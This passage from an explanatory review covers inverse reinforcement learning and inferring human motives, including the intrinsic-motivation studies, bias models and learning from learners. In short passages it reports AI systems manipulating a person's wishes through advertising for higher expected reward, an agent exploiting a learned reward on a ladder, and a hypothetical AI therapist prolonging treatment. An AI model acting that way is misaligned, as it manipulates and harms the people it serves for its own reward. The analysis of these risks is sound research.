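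Armstrong and Mindermann make the problem as easy as possible by assuming that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even then, every reward function fits the person's behaviour, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces that behaviour. An AI system that had to act on this information alone could do very badly. Whatever it did, its shortfall from the best possible result would be at least half as large as the worst possible shortfall under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

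The obvious reply is that simple explanations are more likely than far-fetched ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest. The smoker, who lights up after lunch and tells everyone he wants to quit, could fit any of these:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about him |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward function and outputs his actual behaviour | 0 for everything | He wants nothing |
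| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he actually does, 0 for anything else | He wants exactly what he does and never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he actually does, 0 for anything else | He hates everything he does and always picks the worst option |
| His real planner, fed the negative of any reward function it receives | The negative of his real reward function | He wants to ruin his health, and pursues this so perversely that he seems to want to quit |

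Talking is also behaviour, so each explanation covers his saying that he wants to quit.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Suppose the shortest program for the smoker's behaviour is 10,000 bits long. Any explanation, meaning a planner and reward function that fit him, can generate his behaviour with one more instruction, "run the planner on the reward function", which might take 20 bits. So every explanation must be at least 9,980 bits long, because otherwise the combined program would be shorter than 10,000 bits. The first three explanations in the table add a few trivial instructions, perhaps 50 bits, to the program for his behaviour, so they are about 10,050 bits long, close to the minimum.

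A sensible explanation has to include more detail, such as how strong each of his biases is in different situations. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, where an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay. Anchoring seems to affect bids for chocolate more than bids for wine, and an explanation has to account for such differences. If these details take another 500 bits, and each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, the sensible explanation starts out 2^500 times less probable than one that omits them.

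Armstrong and Mindermann make clear that this last step is a conjecture. They support it with evidence that judgments of what is rational differ between cultures and even change within one person, and with the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. Somebody could still find one, but the fourth explanation in the table doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing both parts of the true explanation takes only a few extra bits, so we can hardly use simplicity to tell what the smoker wants from its exact opposite.

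One could also object that a program's length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language that expresses the sensible explanation as a single symbol, but they would have to know that explanation first. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help much, because the explanation in which he wants nothing takes about as long to run as a program that simply produces his behaviour.

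The ambiguity also gives an AI system a reason to change what people want. Suppose a system could get a result worth 10 by serving a woman's present wishes. It could instead use manipulative advertising to give her a new wish that is very easy to satisfy. If the system assigns a 5% probability to the new wish being what she really wants, and satisfying it would then be worth 300, the expected result is 0.05 × 300 = 15. That is more than 10, even if her present wishes get nothing. The system can therefore have a reason to manipulate her without believing that the new wish is probably what she really wants. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this danger in general terms.

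### Assuming a particular bias

Researchers can narrow the set of possible motives by assuming in advance which mistakes people make. *Learning the preferences of ignorant, inconsistent agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this by building an approximation of hyperbolic discounting into the planner. A hyperbolic discounter values a reward r after a delay of d at roughly r/(1 + d).

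Suppose a cigarette at lunch is worth 5 to a smoker, and breathing easily at football three hours later is worth 12. He discounts hyperbolically, dividing each value by one plus the delay in hours. At eight in the morning, five hours before lunch, the cigarette is worth 5/6 ≈ 0.83 and the football 12/9 ≈ 1.33, so he leaves his cigarettes at home. At lunch the cigarette is worth 5 and the football 12/4 = 3, so he borrows one from a colleague. An exponential discounter would never switch, because both values grow by the same factor as time passes. An observer who assumed exponential discounting would therefore have to treat one of the choices as noise or a change of taste, while under the hyperbolic model both choices fit a man who cares more about football.

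*Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) suggests that knowing about a bias can even make inference easier. But the smoker's choices don't prove that he has this bias. He could be a consistent man who likes both leaving his cigarettes at home and borrowing one at lunch.

Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, accept that researchers can't infer anything useful from behaviour without assumptions, and ask them to state what they are assuming about a person and what they are learning from the data. For example, one researcher could assume that a doctor wants her patients to recover, and learn from her records how reluctant she is to change her routine. Another could assume that she adapts easily, and learn what she wants. From the same records, the first might conclude that the doctor is caring but inflexible,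 and the second that she is flexible but cares mostly about costs. Stating these assumptions lets other people dispute them, though it doesn't make them true.

### What a slightly wrong model costs

No model of human planning will be exactly right, so it matters how much small errors in the model affect the motives we infer. Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function.

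Some wrong assumptions about how a person chooses are harmless. If the randomness in a person's choices doesn't follow the Boltzmann formula, but they still choose the best action more often than any other, a system that assumes the formula can still find the best policy. A system that assumes the person always chooses optimally may not. Wrong assumptions about the discount rate, or about which actions lead to which states, can cause serious errors in all the standard models.

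Suppose a system observes the contented mechanic and settles on the restless reward function, which fits his choices equally well. It then makes plans for him with γ at 0.9 instead of 0.5, perhaps on the assumption that people should care more about the future. Going to the shed and staying there now comes out at 2 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = −7, while staying in the house comes out at 0, so the system would keep him out of the one place he likes. If the shed's potential had been 100 instead of 4, raising γ from 0.5 to 0.51 would have led to the same decision.

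A system that starts with the wrong idea of a mechanic's discount rate has the same problem. Because the two mechanics behave identically, the system must draw the same conclusion about both. At a discount rate where their interests conflict, that conclusion can't be right for both of them.

These are worst cases. A system need not choose the restless reward function, and a system that assumed rewards depend only on where the mechanic is would rule it out. Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny errors in the observed behaviour can cause large errors in the reward function, but they note that their proof covers only people who are almost indifferent to everything, who are probably rare. Their main results describe what can't be guaranteed and do not show how often a system would go wrong in practice. In Chan, Critch and Dragan's simulations, improving the model reduced the error, which gives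 some reason for hope.

A system can also be wrong about the options a person had. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan, who found that such mistakes can sometimes be catastrophic. If a system doesn't know that a shop has run out of fresh coffee, a customer who buys instant will seem to prefer instant. A person's beliefs can also mislead the system. A driver who avoids a bridge because he wrongly thinks it is closed may appear to dislike bridges.

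A system may infer the wrong reward function from a person's choices without a poor fit to reveal the error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a standard noisy model can explain any behaviour in which every action has some chance of being chosen. The model therefore produces a reward function for such behaviour even when that function is not the person's own.

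### Learning the biases from data

A system could learn the bias instead of having a designer choose it. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner and the reward function in separate steps. One version learns how people go wrong in tasks with known rewards, then uses this to interpret behaviour in tasks with unknown rewards. Another starts from a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit the observed behaviour.

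Both methods need an assumption that can't be inferred from behaviour. The first assumes that someone knows what people want in some tasks, and that their biases carry over to others. Paying volunteers to solve puzzles doesn't guarantee that we know what they want, because a volunteer who rushes may want to catch a train. The second assumes that people are nearly rational. This rules out the explanation that a smoker wants to ruin his health, but it could also make the system miss a large, consistent bias. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues found significant practical difficulties with learning biases this way.

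### Changing the situation

Watching someone in different circumstances can remove some ambiguities. Suppose half the engines the mechanic repairs start. He might get a reward of 2 when an engine starts and 0 when it doesn't, or the reverse. Both average 1 per engine, so both predict the same behaviour. If better tools raise the success rate to 90%, the averages become 1.8 and 0.2, and a man who enjoyed failure would probably give up repairing engines. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that sufficiently different environments can guarantee that a learned reward function carries over to new environments, even when the observer can't identify it completely.

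New tools wouldn't help an observer tell the contented mechanic from the restless one, because shaping leaves the best policy unchanged whatever the actions lead to. They also wouldn't help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the observer there already knows what the smoker would do in every situation, and all the absurd explanations still fit.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, test what an observer could learn by interfering. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among several options and learns which ones work, while the observer sees only the choices. If a restaurant serves a good meal on 80% of visits but a diner registers only half of the good meals, she will behave exactly like an accurate diner whose restaurant is good 40% of the time. In simulations of fixed biases like hers, the best methods for telling biased users from unbiased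 ones were right 50% of the time, no better than chance.

Serving her bad meals on purpose wouldn't help tell the diners apart, since both would recognise the meals as bad. Deliberate failures do help detect confirmation bias, where people discount evidence against what they already believe. A biased user sticks with an option that keeps failing after an unbiased user would have given up on it. In the simulations, the observer could tell the two apart quite reliably after forcing 16 failures in a row, or after 27 rounds if it left users free to choose.

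Biechy and colleagues don't recommend trying this on customers, because they think 16 failures in a row would drive most people away, and they want a ban on faking outcomes. They also haven't tested the method on people, who might persist out of loyalty or stop because they are annoyed. The simulations make a good case for testing a suspected bias directly, but the method depends on the observer already suspecting the right bias.

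### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

People routinely judge each other's motives and often agree, although Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. One might be that someone who regularly regrets an action didn't really want to do it. A system that assumed this could count the smoker's cigarette as a mistake and his wish to quit as a value. Without this assumption, it could only treat his regret as another behavior to explain.

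An assumption like this can be wrong. People sometimes regret things only because others disapprove, and a system that always treated regret as showing what a person really wants would help enforce that disapproval. But without any assumptions, the system could not determine whether he wants to quit, so its designers have to choose some assumptions and be open about them.

Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has one particular pair of tens, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want to win the money and call because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and call because his confidence has convinced her that he has the tens. The two motives are opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. Looking inside Alice, as well as at her choice, may reduce how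 much an observer has to assume about her motive.

If Alice were a computer program, we could look for her motive in her code. The code might calculate the odds from the cards and call if she would probably win, or it might judge Bob's hand from his manner and call if she would probably lose. Even then, we would have to be sure that a variable labelled "probability of winning" actually represented that probability. The corresponding parts of Alice's brain have no labels, so a neuroscientist would have to work out what they represent, partly by watching what she does.

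## Telling intrinsic motivation from means to an end

Alice's two possible motives for her poker call were opposites, but an observer can also go wrong when someone's possible motives don't conflict. Suppose a girl called Nina practises the piano for an hour every evening. She may enjoy playing, or be curious about how a difficult piece works. She may like hearing her father praise her, or her grandmother may pay her £3 an hour.

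Psychologists call the first two motives intrinsic, because Nina plays for the sake of playing, and the other two extrinsic. *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019) explains that the distinction arose because theories built on outside rewards couldn't account for why animals and people play and explore without them. Natural selection may have made play rewarding in itself, but Nina needs no further reward to keep playing.

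The difference shows when the payoff stops. If Nina's grandmother runs out of money, Nina will give up if she plays for the £3, but carry on if she enjoys playing. If she is curious, she will also carry on, at least until she has worked the piece out. An AI system that helps to plan her week needs to know why she plays. It could suggest walking a neighbour's dog for £5 if she wants the money, but if she loves the piano, she would lose the best hour of her day by following that suggestion.

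### The free-choice test

One way to tell whether someone values an activity for itself is to remove the payoff and see whether they continue when left alone. In 1971, the psychologist Edward Deci had 24 students solve block puzzles in three sessions, and he paid half of them $1 per puzzle in the second session only. In each session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes, and the students could continue with the puzzles, read magazines or do nothing. From the first session to the third, the time the paid students spent on puzzles during these breaks fell by about 50 seconds, while the unpaid students' time rose by about 28 seconds. The difference between these changes was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

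Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett (1973) got a clearer result with 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised one group a "Good Player" certificate for drawing pictures. A second group drew without being promised anything and got the same certificate as a surprise, and a third group got nothing. One to two weeks later, teachers put the pens out during ordinary play without offering certificates, and observers behind a one-way mirror recorded who used them.

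| | Children | Share of free time spent drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Expected a certificate | 18 | 8.6% |
| Got a certificate as a surprise | 18 | 18.1% |
| Got no certificate | 15 | 16.7% |

Drawing in order to get the certificate reduced children's interest, but receiving it did not, since children who got it as a surprise drew as much as those who got nothing. Lepper and colleagues explained this with Bem's self-perception theory. A child who draws for a certificate has an obvious reason for drawing, so she may conclude that she doesn't much like to draw. Psychologists call the drop in interest the undermining effect.

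### How often rewards do harm

In 1994, Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined the results of 96 experiments and concluded that rewards do not generally reduce intrinsic motivation. They found that praise increased interest, and that rewards had a small negative effect only when people expected a tangible one, such as money or a prize, simply for doing a task.

Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan replied in 1999 with an analysis of 128 experiments. They objected that Cameron and Pierce had included dull tasks, where people had no interest to lose. In their own analysis, tangible rewards reduced the time people later chose to spend on an interesting task by 0.34 standard deviations on average. If the times follow a bell curve, the average rewarded person spent less free time on the task than about 63% of unrewarded people. Even rewards for doing well reduced this time, by 0.28 standard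 deviations. Praise increased it by 0.33 standard deviations, though not reliably in children.

In 2001 Cameron, Katherine Banko and Pierce analysed 145 experiments, separating dull tasks from interesting ones. Rewards made people more likely to return to dull tasks. For interesting tasks, the three researchers agreed with the other side that promising a prize just for taking part, such as a certificate for drawing, harmed motivation. But they found that rewards for meeting a definite standard often did not. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about rewards for doing an interesting task well.

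Rewards can also start an interest. *The role of rewards in motivation*, by Bardach and Murayama, builds on a framework that treats gaining knowledge as rewarding in itself. On this view, Nina's grandmother might pay her through the tedious first year, after which Nina continues because she enjoys the music. The experiments above would mostly fail to detect this, because they follow people for weeks at most and often begin with an activity those people already like.

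Undermining makes the free-choice test hard to interpret for a single person. If Nina stops playing the piano when the money stops, she may never have enjoyed it, or the money may have spoiled it for her. Lepper and colleagues could separate these possibilities because they compared children who expected a reward with similar children who didn't. An AI system that observes only Nina, after her grandmother has already paid her, has no such comparison.

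### Enjoyment in a brain scanner

Murayama, Matsumoto and colleagues (2010), in *Neural basis of the undermining effect of monetary reward on intrinsic motivation*, looked for signs of lost interest in brain activity. Twenty-eight people tried to stop a stopwatch at exactly five seconds, a game that people often play for fun. Half of them earned money for each success in the first of two sessions, and nobody earned money in the second. The people who had earned money then played less when they could do as they liked, and activity in their striatum had dropped much further than in the other group.

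The drop may not mean that they had stopped enjoying the game. Someone who has learned to expect money for a success will be disappointed when a success is unpaid, and that prediction error alone could reduce the response. The finding is also fragile. *The brain correlates of the effects of monetary and verbal rewards* (Albrecht, Abeler and colleagues, 2014) compared money with praise and, according to Ayabe's *Beyond the Undermining Effect*, did not reproduce the drop after money. After praise, the response stayed the same or grew.

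Ayabe repeated the stopwatch game with 54 people, split into three groups of 18 that first played for money, for praise or for no reward. He treated the brain's response during the game as a measure of liking and the number of voluntary games afterwards as a measure of wanting. Once the rewards had stopped, people who had played for money played less in their free time, while those who had played for praise did not. But the brain response stayed steady in both of these groups and fell only in the group that had received no reward. Ayabe interpreted this as money reducing wanting but not liking.

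That reading makes the large assumption that activity in a set of brain regions indicates enjoyment. Marsden, Ma and colleagues (2014), in *Diminished neural responses predict enhanced intrinsic motivation and sensitivity to external incentive*, found that weaker brain responses went with greater intrinsic motivation, which they also measured by free-choice time. The studies differ in their tasks and in the responses they measured, so they may not conflict, but stronger brain activity is not proof of greater enjoyment.

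Ayabe's distinction between wanting and liking fits one result from the 1999 analysis. Tangible rewards had a much weaker effect on how interesting people said a task was than on how long they spent on it in their free time. If free time spent on a task measures wanting, a child who no longer chooses to draw may still like drawing as much as before.

The free-choice test can also overestimate intrinsic motivation. Ryan, Koestner and Deci reported in 1991 that people who thought a task measured their ability, and who had not heard that they did well, often kept working at it in their free time. The time they spent had little to do with how interesting they found it. They seem to have been proving something to themselves. Similarly, Nina could practise alone for hours because she can't bear to be worse than her brother, and the test would count that time as love of music.

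### Curiosity in the pattern of choices

Some researchers look at which of several activities people choose and ask what kind of reward would produce those choices. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) gave 382 people an online game with four families of monsters. Players guessed which of two foods a monster liked and immediately found out whether they were right. Three families followed rules of increasing difficulty, and the fourth family's tastes were random, so nobody could learn them. After 15 compulsory guesses for each family, players made 250 more, choosing the family each time. Everyone earned $1 however well they did. About half expected a test at the end, and the rest could play as they liked.

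A player might choose families by how often she gets them right, or by how fast she is improving, which the researchers call learning progress. They combined the two in a formula for the attraction of each family:

U = w₁ × PC + w₂ × LP

PC is the proportion correct over the last 15 guesses for that family, and LP is the change in that proportion between the earlier and later parts of those guesses. The weights w₁ and w₂ vary from player to player. Suppose a player's recent results look like this:

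| Family | Earlier guesses | Later guesses | PC | LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 90% | 0.90 | 0 |
| Hard but learnable | 50% | 80% | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |

Someone who only wants a challenge (w₁ = −1, w₂ = 0) will favour the random family and make no progress, while someone who only follows progress (w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1) will favour the hard family and learn it.

Ten and colleagues treated the players as Boltzmann-rational and found the weights that best fitted each of them. They then compared this model with simpler ones that used only PC, only LP or pure chance. A formula with more adjustable numbers will nearly always fit better, so they used a score that penalises them:

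AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is how many adjustable numbers the model has, and L is the probability it gives to all of the player's choices together. Lower scores are better. A model of pure chance has nothing to adjust and gives each choice a probability of 1/4, so its score for 250 choices is 500 × ln 4, or about 693. The model with both PC and LP averaged 492, and it beat each of the others for more than 70% of players. That score corresponds to a probability of roughly 38% for a typical choice, compared with 25% by chance. The model therefore captures some of what made a player pick one family at a given moment, but misses most of it. For about four players in ten, it also failed to beat the next-best model by even 2 points.

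About 64% of players who mainly followed progress mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought out low scores.

Ten and colleagues' results also show that a model can fit people's behaviour well without settling whether they value learning as an end in itself. The average weight on progress was almost the same among people who expected a test (0.06 on a standardised scale) and people who didn't (0.08). A student cramming for an exam and a child following her curiosity may likewise track their progress in the same way. We can credit the second group in the study with curiosity because the researchers gave them no test to pass and no bonus to earn.

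Poli, Meyer and colleagues, in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, found something similar with a different task. People stayed longer where they were learning faster, and when they moved on, they favoured places that looked new or where they expected to learn. But researchers don't yet agree on how to define learning progress. *The Curious U* points out that the theory has no standard formula for it and that the term could describe several quite different mechanisms. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that any change in performance should count, including a decline. If Nina's accuracy drops from 80% to 50% because her teacher has changed the fingering, her progress is −0.3 as a signed change and 0.3 as an absolute value. The first formula predicts that she will drop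 the piece, and the second predicts that she will be drawn to it. Chartouny and colleagues call for experiments to distinguish between the definitions.

Researchers have also looked for motives other than curiosity in this way. Franziska Brändle and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, studied 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2. Players start with four elements, such as water and earth, and combine them to make up to 720 objects. The researchers compared models of which combinations players would try. Players tried combinations that seemed likely to work, but they also favoured objects that would let them make many further objects, which the researchers call empowerment. This preference disappeared in a version of the game without meaningful names, presumably because players could no longer guess what an object might be good for.

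Brändle and colleagues treat empowerment as an intrinsic motivation, but a player who wants to complete the collection also needs objects that lead to many others. To show that players want empowerment for its own sake, researchers would have to see them choose it when it no longer helped complete the collection, for instance on the last move of the game.

### When a system learns a means as an end

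Mistaking a means for an end can do far more damage than slightly misjudging someone's tastes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) begins with a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health.

Marklund and colleagues show that a system that confuses means with ends can do as badly as possible, even if it still pushes a person towards things that are good for her. Their proof uses an environment with three states, which we can picture as the life of a pianist who loves concerts and hates rehearsals. On an ordinary day her reward is 0, and she has a 1 in 15 chance of being invited to perform. If invited, she then spends a day rehearsing, with a reward of −1. The next day she can give the concert,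 with a reward of 20, or put it off and rehearse again. After a concert she goes back to waiting.

Her best plan is to rehearse once and perform. A full round takes 17 days on average, including 15 days of waiting, and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 1.12 a day.

A rehearsal day has a low reward but a high value, because a concert comes next. She collects a total reward of 19 in the two days starting with a rehearsal, compared with her two-day average of about 2.2, so a rehearsal day is worth about 16.8 more than an ordinary day. Suppose an AI system learns a reward function that is 85% her true reward and 15% this value.

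| | True reward | Value compared with an ordinary day | What the system learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rehearsal | −1 | 16.8 | 1.7 |
| Concert | 20 | 18.9 | 19.8 |

The system still rates concerts far above rehearsals. But she goes back to waiting after each concert, so by its estimates, rehearsing and performing averages (1.7 + 19.8)/17, or about 1.3 a day. Rehearsing every day averages 1.7, so the system keeps her rehearsing forever. Her true reward is then −1 a day, the lowest possible average.

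In this example, the plan goes wrong once value makes up about 13% of the mixture. If concerts were worth 1,000 and invitations came once in a thousand days, 0.2% would be enough.

The shaping that made the two mechanics indistinguishable doesn't cause this harm because the rewards it adds cancel out, whereas the pianist's system adds a bonus for every rehearsal and never subtracts it.

Standard methods can easily produce this kind of mixture. When people compare two short clips of behaviour, the usual formula assumes they judge only the rewards within the clips. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also consider what is likely to happen next. The pianist knows a concert is coming, so she prefers a clip that ends with a rehearsal to one that ends with an ordinary day, and the system assigns reward to rehearsing itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the clips are one step long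 and connect all the states, the learned reward function is entirely value, apart from a constant, even with unlimited comparisons. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value.

Something similar happened in a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent learned the video game Montezuma's Revenge from human feedback. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but its learned reward function rewarded it for getting near the top, so it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

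The proof covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their exact definition of a mixture is probably too strict for real systems. They expect problems wherever a big reward can't come often and a step towards it is unpleasant but easy to repeat, as is the case with many human goals. Their example is an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Treatment starts by asking a patient to delay washing for a minute, then gradually lengthens the delay. A system that had learned to treat one-minute successes as rewarding might keep asking for them for years, since a cured patient would leave and bring it no more reward. Its makers could fix this once they noticed, but another intermediate step might then cause the same problem.

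### Taking the payoff away

To tell an end from a means, someone has to offer one without the other. The woman's assistant could offer her ice cream that is as healthy as vegetables. If she takes it, she was probably eating the vegetables for her health. An assistant could suggest that Nina play a keyboard with headphones. If she loses interest when her father can't hear her, she was probably playing for his praise.

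These tests are hard to interpret. Like the boy who mends bicycles, Nina may keep playing for weeks after the payoff stops, and even with headphones on she can imagine her father listening. If someone offered her a shortcut that would make her a fine pianist overnight, she might refuse either because she loves practising or because she wants to have earned the skill.

There are also experiments a system shouldn't run to find out. Withholding the £3 may take away Nina's only pocket money, and asking her father to stop praising her for a month would be cruel. Even a harmless experiment needs her consent, or her parents', and once she knows about it she may keep playing to prove that she doesn't play for the money. Paying her in order to stop later would be worse, because the payment could damage the interest the experiment was meant to measure.

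A system can often wait for the payoff to end on its own. *Neurocognitive effects of interest on reward valuation and effort investment* notes that incentives and interest often occur together until one of them fades, for example when a student can no longer earn bonus points. Nina's grandmother will go on holiday, and her piano exam will pass. But other things usually change at the same time. If the exam falls just before the summer, Nina will have more time to play and more friends asking her to come out.

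The system could also ask her to imagine the change: "If you could already play this piece perfectly, would you still sit down tonight?" This is easy to ask, and people are often fairly good at reporting their current reasons. She might say that she does the scales for the £3 and would play the rest anyway.

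## Inferring the preferences of someone who is still learning them

Asking Nina whether she would still sit down at the piano tonight works only if she already knows what she likes. A child in her first month of lessons doesn't know yet, and neither does an adult who has just taken up running or moved abroad. Many of their choices are experiments to find out what they like. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that every choice reflects a settled preference, with some error, so they misinterpret these experiments.

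Suppose Leila starts a job at an office where the canteen serves curry and soup. Curry gives her 1 point more reward than soup, but the cooking varies and she takes a while to notice. She has each dish 50 times in her first 100 lunches. In the next 100 she picks curry 73 times, as the Boltzmann formula predicts for a difference of 1 and a rationality β of 1. An assistant that pools the whole record counts 123 curries in 200 lunches, or 61.5%, and infers a difference of

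ln(0.615 / 0.385) ≈ 0.47

This is less than half the true figure. The assistant can't detect the error from the totals, because someone with a settled but milder preference would choose curry just as often. It would get the right answer if it ignored the first 100 lunches, but to do that it would have to know when Leila stopped experimenting, and people rarely stop all at once.

Pooling can also reverse the inferred preference. If a bad curry in Leila's first week had put her off curry for two months, the assistant would have concluded that she preferred soup.

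### Improvement as a clue

In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) proposed treating the learning itself as evidence. They imagine Alice learning a Japanese board game by playing against her grandfather, while Bob, who speaks no Japanese, watches. Bob sees which moves she gives up and which she keeps, and may work out the aim of the game well enough to beat them both. A beginner can show him what to avoid, which an expert seldom would.

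Their method assumes that the learner improves in a particular way. She works out how good each action would be if she carried on as before afterwards, and then shifts towards the better ones:

π₂(a | s) ∝ exp(Q₁(s, a) / α)

Here π₂ is her new policy, and Q₁ is the return she expects from action a in state s under her old policy, including a bonus for keeping her choices varied. The number α sets how much randomness she keeps. An observer can recover Q₁ from the new policy, apart from a constant in each state, and use the old policy to work out how much of Q₁ comes from later steps. Subtracting that part leaves the reward for the action itself. Jacq and colleagues prove that observing one such improvement is enough to recover the reward function up to shaping, the ambiguity that made the two mechanics indistinguishable. The observer must know both policies exactly, along with α, the discount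 rate and how the environment works.

Leila's lunches have no later steps to subtract. If she went from 50/50 to 73/27 in one improvement with α at 1, the observer would calculate ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, which is correct.

In a small simulated maze, one improvement raised a learner's score from −19.7 to 0.72. An agent trained on the reward function inferred from that one step scored 5.68, the maximum. In harder tests with four simulated robots, Jacq and colleagues gave the observer only samples of behaviour. On three robots, the observer outperformed the learner it had watched. On the fourth, a hopping robot, it did worse than the learner had done at the start of the observations. The researchers suspect that the learner fell over so often that the observer took lying on the ground to be rewarding. They didn't test this explanation, but an observer can mistake a beginner's most common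 errors for goals.

People also get worse at things for a while as they learn, which the method doesn't allow for. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume only that the learner adjusts her policy in the direction that seems to increase her reward fastest, even if a step sometimes overshoots. For Leila, let θ be the logarithm of her odds of choosing curry. Each adjustment is then

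change in θ = η × P(curry) × P(soup) × (r_curry − r_soup)

where η (eta) is her learning rate. If she starts at 50/50 and η is 0.4, θ rises by 0.4 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.1, and her chance of choosing curry rises to 52.5%. An observer who could measure this small change would know the full difference in reward long before she settled down. But an observer who thought η was 0.2 would infer a difference of 2, much as an observer with the wrong β misjudges how strongly people feel.

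Ramponi and colleagues can estimate the learning rates from the data, but only relative to the size of the rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes that the observer knows the learning rate and that it is small. That assumption would be hard to justify for people, because even in mice the learning rate depends on the time between rewards.

Ramponi and colleagues' method recovered a good reward function for the hopping robot, but the researchers had already specified that the reward depended on how far the robot moved and how much effort it used. This gave the method an advantage over the earlier one, which had to learn its reward function without that information.

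### Helping someone who is still finding out

An assistant that orders Leila's lunch has to act before it knows what she likes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this situation mathematically. In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards, like a gambler at a row of slot machines. In the paper's version, Leila asks for a dish each day, and the assistant orders either that dish or another. She eats it and finds out how good it is. The assistant sees only her requests, so it has to judge each meal by what she asks for next.

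Success is measured by regret, the reward lost compared with having the best option every time. If Leila already knew her tastes and made only random slips, the assistant could order whatever she asked for most often, and its total expected regret would never exceed a fixed limit. Nobody who is still learning their tastes can match this, because even the best strategy's regret keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of meals.

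An assistant that always orders the dish a person requests most often can settle permanently on the wrong one if she is still learning what she likes. Suppose she knows how good the soup is, tries the curry once, gets a bad portion and asks for soup from then on. The assistant treats this as an informed preference and orders soup every day, so neither of them learns that she would prefer curry. Chan and colleagues show that the assistant can avoid this by occasionally ordering each dish regardless of what she asks for, at longer and longer intervals. As long as she asks most often for the dish that has been best so far, the share of meals that aren't the best dish falls towards zero.

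Chan and colleagues found that better learners aren't always easier to help. Suppose Leila follows a rule called win-stay-lose-shift, asking for the same dish again if the last meal was good and a different one if it was bad. On her own she would never settle on a dish, because one bad portion makes her abandon even the best one. But the assistant can infer from each request whether she liked the last meal, so it can keep a tally and choose as well as the best possible learner would. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, this learner's regret with help averaged 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best learner without help.

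A skilled learner weighs each meal against everything she has eaten before, so one request may reveal little about the last meal. Simulated learners whose first five requests carried more information about the best option had lower regret with the assistant's help (correlation −0.82). Win-stay-lose-shift was less useful when the learner's choices always took effect, since a request made to inform the assistant could then leave her with a worse meal.

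An assistant that wrongly assumed the learner already knew her preferences made four of the five kinds of learner worse off. An assistant trained with a learner who usually picks the best option so far, and occasionally a random one, helped all four imperfect learners. An assistant trained with a nearly perfect learner made most of those four worse off. All the learners were computer programs, so the results don't show which assistant would suit a real person.

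### What an observer could learn at best

Chan and colleagues wanted to choose good options for the learner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask how much an observer could find out about the learner's rewards just by watching her. In their setting, the learner repeatedly acts and sees her rewards, while the observer sees only her actions and revises its estimate of her reward function after each one. Some of their results concern a single repeated choice, such as lunch, and others tasks in which each action affects the next situation.

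They consider two assumptions about the learner. A no-regret learner may choose in any way she likes, as long as her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero:

T × R*(best option) − [R*(a₁) + … + R*(a_T)] ≤ f(T), where f(T)/T → 0

R* is her true reward function, and a₁ to a_T are her choices. If f(T) is √T, for example, her total regret is at most 10 after 100 lunches and at most 100 after 10,000, so the upper limit on her average regret per lunch falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

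At every stage, a converging Boltzmann learner applies the Boltzmann formula, with a fixed β, to her current estimates of the rewards. Those estimates approach the true rewards fast enough that their average error shrinks towards zero.

Whether an observer has succeeded depends on what it needs to know. Suppose the canteen adds salad, and the true rewards are 1 for curry, 0.9 for soup and 0 for salad. An observer estimates 1 for curry, 0 for soup and 0.9 for salad. The estimate identifies the best option correctly, so ordering curry loses nothing. But it predicts Leila's choices badly. With β at 1, it implies that she will pick salad 40% of the time, when the true figure is 16%. Its largest error in any one reward is 0.9. These last two measures matter if the curry runs out, because the estimate then favours salad over soup.

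Abdel Sadek and colleagues obtained the same pattern of results for single choices and for longer tasks:

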